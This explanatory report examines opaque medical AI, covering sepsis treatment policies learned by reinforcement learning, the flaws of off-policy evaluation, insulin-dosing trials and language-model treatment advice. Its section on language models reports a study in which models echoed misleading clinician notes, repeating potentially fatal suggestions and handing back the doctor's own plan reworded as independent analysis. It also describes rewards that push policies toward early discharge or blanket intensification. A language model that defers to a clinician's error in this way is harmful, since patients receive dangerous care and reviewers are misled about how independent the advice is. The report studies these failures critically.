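# Medical AI whose treatment decisions doctors cannot follow: safety, human review and regulation

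## What does it mean that no human understands a medical AI's decision?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs clinical tasks such as reading scans, estimating risks or choosing a drug and its dose. Much of it is clinical decision support (CDS), which gives clinicians recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to them. Other systems act on their own output. Both kinds can produce opaque decisions, in which a clinician can see the input and output but no human can follow how the system got from one to the other.

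Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* describes Joseph Coates, who was expected to die of POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder. David Fajgenbaum, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed an unconventional combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids that came from an AI model for finding new uses for existing drugs. Coates took it, became eligible for a stem cell transplant and is now in remission.

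A doctor who received the same proposal with only the patient's record and the names of the drugs could confirm the diagnosis, check the doses and look up the side effects. But nothing on her screen would explain why this patient should get this combination. If she asked for an explanation, she might well get one, but she would still have to find out whether it gave the real reason.

### Where the opacity comes from

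"Nobody understands this" can mean several things. The company may keep the model's design and training data secret. Its engineers then know things that the doctor does not, and a contract or a law could require them to tell her. Alternatively, the information may be available, but the doctor lacks the training to use it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, takes both cases from a classification by Jenna Burrell, who distinguished them from opacity caused by the complexity of machine learning.

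Lack of time has much the same effect as lack of training. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reviews research that found that physicians in outpatient care spend nearly half of their working day on electronic records and desk work. A doctor with that schedule may never work through a system's logic, even if they are able to.

Medical researchers may also not know why a treatment works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of its effect. This gap is separate from whether anyone can follow the software's decision. A simple published rule might recommend lithium, for example, and a neural network might recommend a thoroughly understood antibiotic through calculations that no one can trace.

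These problems have different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, clinicians benefit from teaching and free time, and laboratory research may eventually explain how the drug works. None of these helps much when a model is too large to trace. A company could publish every number in its model without making a single decision easier to follow. In this report, an opaque decision is one made by a model too large to trace.

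### Training opacity and inference opacity

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses a distinction between inference opacity and training opacity from earlier philosophical work on neural networks. A model has *inference opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It has *training opacity* when they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters, which are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns and that then determine its output.

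Inference opacity comes mostly from a model's size. As Hatherley and colleagues point out, these models often contain millions of parameters, far more than anyone can hold in mind. A hospital with access to the model could print out every multiplication behind one patient's proposal, and a reader still wouldn't understand it. It is hard even to tell whether two networks compute the same thing, because reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the result, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways (10!). Size can also make simple methods opaque. Anyone can follow a decision tree, which is a nested set of if-then questions, when it has five questions, but nobody can follow one with a million.

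The order of the training records is another cause of training opacity. Networks usually learn from small batches of records, and each batch adjusts the parameters left by the previous one, so the order can change the final model. Retraining on the same records in a different order may produce a model whose behaviour depends on different past patients. This can happen even with a two-parameter formula simple enough to check by hand.

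A doctor treating one patient faces inference opacity, while training opacity is the problem for an investigator who wants to know which old records led a model to make a series of bad proposals. To find out, the investigator would need something close to a full history of the training.

### How four kinds of system reach an output

The oldest kind of medical AI follows written rules. MYCIN, a 1970s program for choosing antibiotics, used rules that people had encoded by hand from expert knowledge (Rokach, 2026, *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*). A clinician can read the rule that produced the advice and dispute it on medical grounds.

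A statistical predictor turns patient data into a number, usually a probability, using weights learned from past cases. In an invented score for the risk of death, z = −4 + 0.03 × age + 0.5 × blood lactate, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^−z). For a 70-year-old with a lactate of 4, z is 0.1 and the risk is about 52%. With a lactate of 2, the risk would be about 29%. The doctor can see exactly how much the lactate contributed, and could object that the patient's lactate is high for a harmless reason. Hildt lists this kind of model (logistic regression) as inherently explainable, along with decision trees and Bayesian models. If a deep neural network makes the prediction, the doctor still gets a percentage, but the weights are no use to her. She can look at the inputs, the output and the model's accuracy in past tests.

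Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state, to maximise a numerical reward such as survival over a sequence of decisions. Rokach describes a registered trial in which such an algorithm controls anaesthetic dosing during surgical abortions. It monitors vital signs and the depth of sedation and keeps adjusting the infusion to hold the patient within a preset range, without an anaesthesiologist taking part in the decisions. A clinician can inspect the measurements, the dose and the reward that the designers chose. It is harder to explain why the policy selected a particular dose at a particular moment, because that dose may be meant to produce a patient state that allows for higher reward several steps later.

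A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to produce text; in medicine, developers use LLMs to question patients, read records and propose treatment. *Artificial Authority* describes LLMs as estimating the likelihood of sequences of words given a prompt, rather than reasoning from first principles or clinical experience. We can infer little from this about how good the answers are. The clinician can read the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, and the answer, which often includes reasons in fluent medical prose.

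Those reasons are a *post hoc explanation*, an account that the model itself or a separate method produces after the decision. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually determined the output. An LLM can propose a drug because of an irrelevant phrase in the notes and then write a medically sound paragraph in favour of it, and a reader could not detect this from the paragraph alone.

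Real products mix these kinds. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a rule-based core that holds the clinical logic, with LLMs around it to catch mismatches with the patient's recent history. A doctor using such a system could trace one part of a recommendation but might have to take another part on trust.

### Degrees of autonomy

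How much a system may do without a doctor is a separate matter from how it works. The cautious end of the range is *shadow mode*, in which the system runs on real patients' data and staff record its outputs but do not act on them. Rokach sorted 8,532 AI trials on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and put 1,802 of them (21%) at this stage. These counts are approximate because LLMs did most of the sorting by reading registry entries.

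The next level above shadow mode is advice, which a clinician may use or ignore. Under *prior review*, the system drafts a specific decision and a clinician must approve it before it takes effect. Under *retrospective review*, a clinician checks the decision after it takes effect. Both kinds of reviewers often report *concordance*, the share of cases in which the reviewing doctor agrees with the AI's decision. At the highest level, nobody reviews individual decisions.

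A veto falls somewhere between prior and retrospective review, because the decision goes ahead unless a doctor stops it in time. A Chinese team used this arrangement in a trial of daGOAT, an algorithm that prescribed a drug to prevent severe graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. The developers call daGOAT an autonomous AI agent in *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*.

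The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to report and bill for services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, describes three levels of autonomous software. At Level I, a clinician must accept or reject each recommendation. Level II allows a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless a clinician intervenes. Most people would not call Level I autonomous. It is more useful to define an *autonomous system* as one whose decision reaches the patient without a clinician approving it first, which covers Levels II and III.

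In *The Clinician's Veto*, a paper partly prompted by Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribers about AI that prescribes without a physician reviewing each decision. Support dropped steeply, from 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions to 14% for the same refills in patients with complex conditions, and to 5% or less for new prescriptions and refills of high-risk drugs. The team recruited through email lists, so the exact figures may not apply to prescribers in general.

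Recorded approvals can also overstate how much doctors check. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a doctor who approves everything makes prior review a formality. Some designs therefore include a *hard stop*, a fixed condition under which the system must not treat the patient and must hand the case to a doctor. A hard stop works even if the doctor isn't paying attention to the other cases.

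### Acting alone on a known rule, advising from an unknown one

A medical system can have more freedom to act than another and still be easier to understand. For example, no clinician approves the doses set by Control-IQ, which runs on an insulin pump made by Tandem, but people can understand how it sets them. It predicts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead and uses the prediction to reset the dose every five minutes, as *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* explains.

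*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* lists the thresholds at which the insulin pump changes its dose. In standard mode, the pump reduces background insulin if it predicts a glucose level below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it if the prediction is below 70. It increases background insulin if the prediction is above 160. Above 180, it also calculates a correction dose aimed at 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it, at most once an hour, so a full correction of 2 units becomes 1.2. If the pump receives no glucose sensor readings for 20 minutes, it returns to the wearer's preset programme. Few wearers could reproduce the prediction by hand, but anyone who has the predicted value can work out what the pump will do.

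Hildt describes a neural network in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. It gave no reasons for its alerts and could not send an ambulance itself. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations, poor training and the number of false alarms may have contributed, but no study has tested which of them did. Keeping a human in charge of the opaque system limited the harm it could do, but in this case also seems to have cancelled its benefit.

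A system can also be both opaque and autonomous, like the one in the anaesthesia trial. Another example is software already used in parts of sub-Saharan Africa to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) reports that its makers designed it to work without a trained human reader because radiologists are scarce there. In an early validation in Tanzania, the software had an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning that it scored a patient with tuberculosis higher than one without about 84% of the time. MYCIN is an example of the remaining combination, with readable rules and a purely advisory role.

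Rokach found only 184 trials of systems that can change treatment without mandatory review of each decision, about 2% of the total, and 68% of those concerned glucose control. Much of the experience with medical AI acting alone therefore comes from glucose control, which has a frequent, objective measurement and rules that people can write down. That experience may not transfer to choosing a cancer drug.

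Official categories do not reflect how opaque a system is either. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the classification is based on a system's output and is deliberately neutral about the underlying technology. The CPT appendix requires autonomous software to report the scores or classes it derives, which helps somewhat, but it may still be impossible to trace how the software reached them.

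### Understanding, predicting and verifying

The doctor with the strange drug combination might want to *understand* the decision, which means having a faithful explanation of it. She might want to *predict* the system, which means being able to say what it would propose for the next patient, or for this one if their kidneys were worse. She might also want to *verify* the result by checking whether the treatment worked as intended.

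A person can predict what a system will recommend without knowing whether the recommendation is correct. A nurse may learn that a system always lowers the dose when blood pressure falls, and predict this correctly every time, even if the lower dose is always wrong. Hatherley and colleagues still count prediction as a real form of understanding, which they call functional. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations made people better at anticipating how a model's output would change with its input, and argue that a doctor with this skill can better decide how much weight to give the output. That seems right for the kinds of patient she has seen the system handle, but the argument is much weaker for unusual cases, where she has nothing to extrapolate from.

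People can verify a model's decision without understanding the model, as long as they can observe a result. A glucose sensor supplies one within minutes. Coates's remission is also a result, but it cannot show how he would have done on another regimen or how the model's proposals would turn out in the next hundred patients. When a drug is meant to prevent a stroke ten years from now, no single patient's result can show whether it was the right choice, so researchers have to compare groups. They can run a trial or, more cheaply, use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new policy would have done from records of patients treated under another one. Either way, they are usually verifying the system's average performance, while the doctor is deciding how to treat one person.

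Hatherley and colleagues accept that information about reliability can help to justify following or overriding an opaque system. They also set out three worries, from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, about doing without understanding: the clinician may have no justification for accepting the output, may miss a bias behind it, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. A good track record partly answers the first worry, and testing across groups of patients can expose many biases, but disagreement is harder to resolve. Suppose the doctor thinks the combination too toxic for this man, and a model with an excellent record still ranks it first. The record shows how often the model has been right about patients like those in its tests, but not whether her objection rests on something missing from the model's data. If verification is enough for safety, she should usually defer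 unless she can show that he differs from the patients in those tests. If safety requires understanding, she should hold off until someone can explain why the drugs would suit him.

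## How can an AI come to choose a drug or dose that doctors cannot follow?

Most systems that learn to choose treatments learn from hospital records, which show what doctors gave each patient and how the patient did afterwards. Reinforcement learning uses these records to build a policy for choosing treatments. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, but the policy can recommend a dose that few doctors would have chosen, and the basis for that dose is spread across the records of thousands of other patients.

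The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the right balance between the two, and practice varies enormously. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to work it out from patient records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Their system, the AI Clinician, was a research model that used only old data, but its method and the arguments about it apply to most later work.

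### From records to a dose

The team started with 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and the fluids already given. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 patient states, each a group of blocks with similar measurements. No doctor chose these states, and they need not match any diagnosis a doctor would recognise.

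The policy chose from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. For each treatment, the levels were no dose and four dose ranges. The policy did not cover antibiotics, surgery or any other treatment. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, and there were no other rewards.

Reinforcement learning then gives each action in each state a value. This is the average reward that follows if the patient receives that action now and the policy's choices from then on:

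Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients in state s who moved to state s′ after action a, R(s′) is any reward for reaching s′, and V(s′) is the value of s′ if treatment continues under the policy. The sum is over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in the AI Clinician, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

An invented example, without the discount, shows how this produces a dose. Suppose 90% of patients in an "improving" state survive, so its value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. In a "worsening" state 40% survive, so its value is −20. Among unstable patients given a low dose of vasopressor, 60% moved to the improving state and 40% to the worsening one, so this action has a value of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × (−20) = 40. Unstable patients given more fluid split evenly between the two states, so that action has a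 value of 30. The policy therefore assigns the low dose of vasopressor to unstable patients.

In the real system, the values of the later states also depend on the treatment choices made there. The algorithm therefore began with a random policy, calculated all the values, switched every state to its highest-valued action, and repeated the last two steps until nothing changed.

The finished policy fits into a table with 750 rows. A doctor could look up her patient's state and see that the recommended dose has a value of 40 and her preferred dose has a value of 30, but it would be much harder for her to say why. Each number depends on the values of the states that patients moved to next, which depend on the states after those, and the table covers up to 18,750 pairs of state and action. Other groups use neural networks instead of a table, so there are no rows to look up.

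The states can be arbitrary. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's makers, learned a sepsis policy from the same Boston database with 100 states. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Picking among the 25 actions at random would give 4%. The recommended dose therefore depended heavily on a random number with no medical meaning, so doctors could not have worked it out by clinical reasoning.

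### The AI Clinician's results

The AI Clinician's developers tested their policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. They estimated its value at 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, against 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations, and it rose as doses went further above or below them.

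The first of these results is suspiciously high. If m is the share of patients who die, a policy's value can be at most 100 × (1 − 2m), so a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% die. Among the test patients, 16.4% died in hospital. For the estimate to be right, changing the amounts of two familiar treatments would have had to prevent more than half of those deaths. According to the same paper, all attempts to develop new treatments for the disease over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality. Such a large improvement is possible, but an error in the estimate seems much more likely.

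### How a policy learns the wrong lesson

Sicker patients get more treatment, and they also die more often. If the records do not fully capture how sick a patient was, treatment looks harmful. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 5% to 4% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it in 100 of 1,000 mild cases and 900 of 1,000 severe ones. Altogether, 364 of the 1,000 treated patients die (36.4%), compared with 95 of the 1,000 untreated patients (9.5%). An algorithm that cannot tell mild from severe cases would learn to withhold the drug, even though it lowers the death rate in both groups.

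Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Hardly any had gone without it, so the algorithm had no evidence that withholding treatment was harmful. The AI Clinician's developers had to correct a related problem by hand. When doctors judge further treatment futile, they stop vasopressors, and the patient dies soon afterwards. The developers excluded these patients because their doctors were no longer trying to prolong survival.

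The set of actions an AI can choose from can also skew its recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. The algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

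Rarely used treatments can mislead an algorithm even when the records contain everything relevant. Suppose a treatment saves 60% of patients in a given clinical state, but only five patients received it. There is an 8% chance that all five survived. If there are ten such treatments, all equally good, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 55%. An algorithm that picks the highest value will then pick a treatment with a perfect record, though it is no better than the others. The AI Clinician ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which removes the worst cases, but five patients are still very few.

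The reward the AI learns from is meant to represent the patient's health. Few would dispute survival as a reward, but it is known only at the end, so it is difficult to tell which of many doses helped. More frequent rewards make learning easier but are also easier to define badly. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a reward for short hospital stays can favour discharging people too early. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal treatment for a bowel disease, always intensifying treatment had the highest estimated reward (0.864, against 0.063 for the doctors' own decisions) because that reward ignored the burden of the treatment. The researchers preferred a policy that took the burden into account and intensified treatment selectively.

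Blood pressure looks like a better candidate, since doctors already try to raise it in sepsis. Jeter and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* for more attention to such short-term goals. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that trials comparing blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes worsened survival. A policy could therefore improve all these measurements while more patients die. The AI Clinician's makers seem to have had the better argument, although not using short-term goals left them with very little feedback per patient.

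Finally, hospitals change, and a policy learned from the Boston records reflects the antibiotics, staffing and habits of 2001 to 2012. Zhao warns that researchers often hide this by splitting their data at random, so that patients from the same years appear in both training and testing. Testing on later years would be a better check. Even then, if doctors follow the policy, it will change which states patients end up in, and the records may barely cover some of those states.

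### Why the records say least about the boldest policies

To catch these errors before a patient receives the dose, researchers must evaluate the new policy without having treated anyone under it. They use off-policy evaluation, and most of its methods rely on importance sampling. Importance sampling gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, so that they stand in for everyone. At each step, the method divides the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios. If the policy always picks a single treatment at each step, one disagreement with the doctor makes the weight zero.

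Suppose a hospital stay has ten decisions, and at each one doctors choose the policy's action with probability 0.7. The share of patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Of 10,000 patients, about 280 remain, and each represents about 35 patients in the estimate. If the policy departs further from practice, so that doctors choose its action with probability 0.3, the share falls to 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A database of 10,000 patients would then most likely contain no match. If it contained one, that patient would carry a weight of about 170,000, and the estimate would depend on whether that one person lived or died.

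Researchers can therefore learn a fair amount from records about a policy that resembles current practice, but almost nothing about one that breaks with it. A system that had found something doctors don't know would have a policy of the second kind.

The patients who match also tend to have shorter stays. If the probability of matching at each step is 0.7, 34% of three-step stays match throughout, but only 1% of thirteen-step stays do. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, only 25 on average counted towards the estimate for the learned policy. These patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, against 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice kept only 167 patients, since individual doctors often choose something else.

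With so few patients, an absurd policy can score highest. Under one standard estimator, the highest-scoring policy that Gottesman and colleagues tested was never to give fluids or vasopressors to anyone. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those who had needed neither, and most of them did well. Jeter and colleagues pointed out the same problem in the AI Clinician's own evaluation, where the zero-drug policy scored above the doctors in most runs.

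Komorowski and colleagues answered that the zero-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients, and that their policy could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that the AI Clinician doesn't amount to a policy of never treating, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were as sick as the rest. The team had also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. Every patient history then has a weight above zero, but all else being equal, one disagreement between the doctor and the recommendation still makes a history count about 2,400 times less.

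They also argued that the AI Clinician recommends only treatments that doctors use. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one. A 5% match may be enough to estimate the average result of a single decision in a state with many recorded decisions. It doesn't help much with whole courses of treatment, because if doctors agreed with a policy only 5% of the time at each of ten steps, about one history in ten trillion would match.

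Researchers can fill the gaps with a simulated patient built from the same records. The AI Clinician's developers checked theirs and found that it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. However, the simulated patients in this check received the doctors' treatment, for which data are plentiful, so the match is weak evidence of how accurate the simulation is for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem when their simulation gave the learned policy a value of about 70, on a scale where 50 already meant that no patients died.

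The AI Clinician's graph of mortality against distance from the recommended dose showed that patients did best when their doses matched its recommendations, but I don't see how this kind of graph can count in favour of any policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew one for their own policy, one for a policy that chose doses at random and one for a policy that never treated anybody. Their own policy produced a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the doctor and the policy agreed. The other two also produced U shapes, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Most doses are small and the sickest patients get the large ones, so nearly any recommendation will be far from what the sickest patients received.

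Some of Jeter's other objections are weaker. His group rebuilt the system with their own model and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. As Komorowski and colleagues said, the results therefore cannot show how the original behaves, and one patient for whom the rebuilt version gave odd advice proves little. They conceded that four-hour blocks are "quite coarse" and wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

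Gottesman and colleagues concluded more generally that nobody should expect retrospective data to reveal an amazing treatment that doctors never tried. Records can help identify which of the treatments doctors already use work best. This is still useful, and it would also produce recommendations that are easier for doctors to assess.

### Later systems

More recent studies often address a narrower question. In the OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues looked only at when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors add vasopressin when the usual vasopressor, norepinephrine, does not raise blood pressure enough. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that they trained the model on more than 3,500 patients and validated it on nearly 11,000 others. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin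 in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, while doctors waited until 0.37.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, project a large benefit, with an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this would reduce the figure to about 35%. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show a relative risk of 0.95, which would reduce it only to 38%, and the confidence interval includes no effect. Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug rather than when, so better timing might achieve more. Murray and colleagues still think their result is better than one would expect and advise caution.

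They also found several of the older problems. The reward was −20 for a death and +1 each time the norepinephrine dose went down, so twenty reductions could roughly cancel out a death. The model described patients with 14 current measurements and left out antibiotics, culture results and whether surgeons had removed the source of the infection. The study's E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could explain the whole effect if it made both early vasopressin and the outcome about 46% more likely. How quickly a patient got the right antibiotic could plausibly be such a factor.

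HospiMedica also reports that patients did worse when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the model recommended. This may not support the model's timing, because doctors probably start the drug very early in patients who are deteriorating fast, and those patients would do worse in any case.

On the other hand, OVISS's recommendation to start vasopressin earlier is simple enough for a doctor to state in a sentence, so it can be tested without the algorithm. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomised comparison in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Depending on the period, a hospital's doctors follow a strategy of adding vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach a norepinephrine equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4. The trial will help to settle whether starting earlier is better on average, but not whether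 the OVISS policy picks the right moment for each patient.

Insulin is a much easier case because glucose readings are frequent. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used records from 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They trained a "patient model" to predict how glucose responds to treatment. They then trained a dosing policy by trying out doses on this simulated patient, while also training it to imitate doctors' prescriptions to keep its doses within a reasonable range.

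The team compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past cases, measuring error against the doses an expert panel preferred. The system's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The team then treated 16 patients with the system for five days. Their mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and their time in the target range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

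The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the algorithm. The patients were in hospital specifically to get their glucose under control, with regular meals and close attention, and they might well have improved if doctors had chosen the doses. Doctors also saw each recommendation and adopted 90.2% of them, so the trial tested the system combined with doctors' review.

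*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared a machine-learning system for insulin doses with senior endocrinologists. Over five days, hospital patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, according to the summary in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the system was not meaningfully worse, and may or may not have been better. This is good evidence that software can match specialists at a task they already do well, but not that it can find treatments beyond what they know.

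Outside glucose control, most learned policies have not been tested in clinical use. A 2025 system, trained on a European registry of past treatments, chooses drug combinations against *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* warns against using it yet to make decisions for new patients. Across the field, Zhao's review finds many policies learned from old data but few tests of what happens when clinicians use them.

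### Treatment advice from language models

LLMs choose a treatment differently. The system splits text into short pieces called tokens, calculates a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text might start with a patient's history, test results, retrieved guidelines and a doctor's question, and after a few hundred steps it also contains a drug and a dose. This procedure does not have to calculate the patient's chance of survival under each option, as Q does in reinforcement learning. The model's parameters reflect a great deal of medical writing, and its advice may be excellent, but there is no table of values to inspect. Because picking tokens can involve chance, the same question may also get different answers.

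Some doctors think this advice is already better than their own. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who list recommending treatments among the tasks at which LLMs surpass physicians. But most of the individual studies the article describes are about taking a history or reaching a diagnosis. In the one on treatment, a 2023 randomised trial, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. One co-author, Neal Khosla, runs the AI company Curai Health, and another, Vinod Khosla, has invested in it and in OpenAI.

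Anything in the prompt can change the probabilities, including the doctor's own opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that opinion in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before it answered. Each model first received the case alone. It then received the case with either an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, or a list from a fictional clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that could delay the right care or harm the patient. The instructions told the model to do its own analysis.

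With the expert's notes, every configuration included the correct diagnosis in its answer more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain must be copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. The misleading notes reduced accuracy by 5.4 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing.

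The expert's notes also changed the next steps a model recommended. Its recommendations shared at least three items with the expert's in 53.8% of runs with the notes, compared with 20.3% without them. A doctor who writes down her plan and then asks for a second opinion may therefore get part of her own plan back, reworded to look like an independent analysis. If a hospital then measures how often the model and its doctors agree, agreement will look better than it should.

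Clinicians had rated each harmful suggestion by the worst injury it could cause, from mild harm to death. On average, the models repeated 58.4% of the suggestions rated mild and 32.1% of those that could be fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. The experiment put dangerous suggestions into the prompt on purpose, so these figures do not measure how often the same models give dangerous advice in ordinary use. They do show that a model can pass on a doctor's mistake even when it is given the whole case.

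Two fairly simple measures helped. Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, which recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which reduced the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. This second measure can remove bad suggestions that appear only occasionally, but not an error that the model makes nearly every time. It would also discard a correct but unusual treatment that appeared in, say, only eight of the 20 runs.

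## Can testing show that a treatment is safe when nobody can say why it works?

Doctors can test an unfamiliar treatment even when nobody can follow how an AI chose it. They can give it to some patients, give others the usual care, and compare the results. Doctors have accepted many drugs on this kind of evidence without knowing how the drugs work, so perhaps they could accept an AI's decisions in the same way.

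### The argument from unexplained drugs

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus or trend towards one. Writers on both sides repeatedly cited the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy before explanation.

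London argues that doctors often can't say how a disease develops or how a treatment works, and that the theories they do have are less reliable than the results of careful trials. Evidence that patients do better with a treatment is therefore what justifies it. The same kind of evidence can support an AI's decisions. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will harm some patients.

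Doctors have prescribed some common drugs without fully knowing how they work. Trials showed that metformin lowers blood sugar, and it became a standard first treatment for type 2 diabetes while researchers were still arguing about how it works. How acetaminophen (paracetamol) relieves pain is still partly unclear. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain.

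Plausible explanations have supported harmful treatments. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, reasoning that taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. Trials eventually found that patients lived just as long after smaller operations. Researchers also had biological reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in the 1990s they stopped a large trial early because participants who took it with a form of vitamin A were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than those on placebo.

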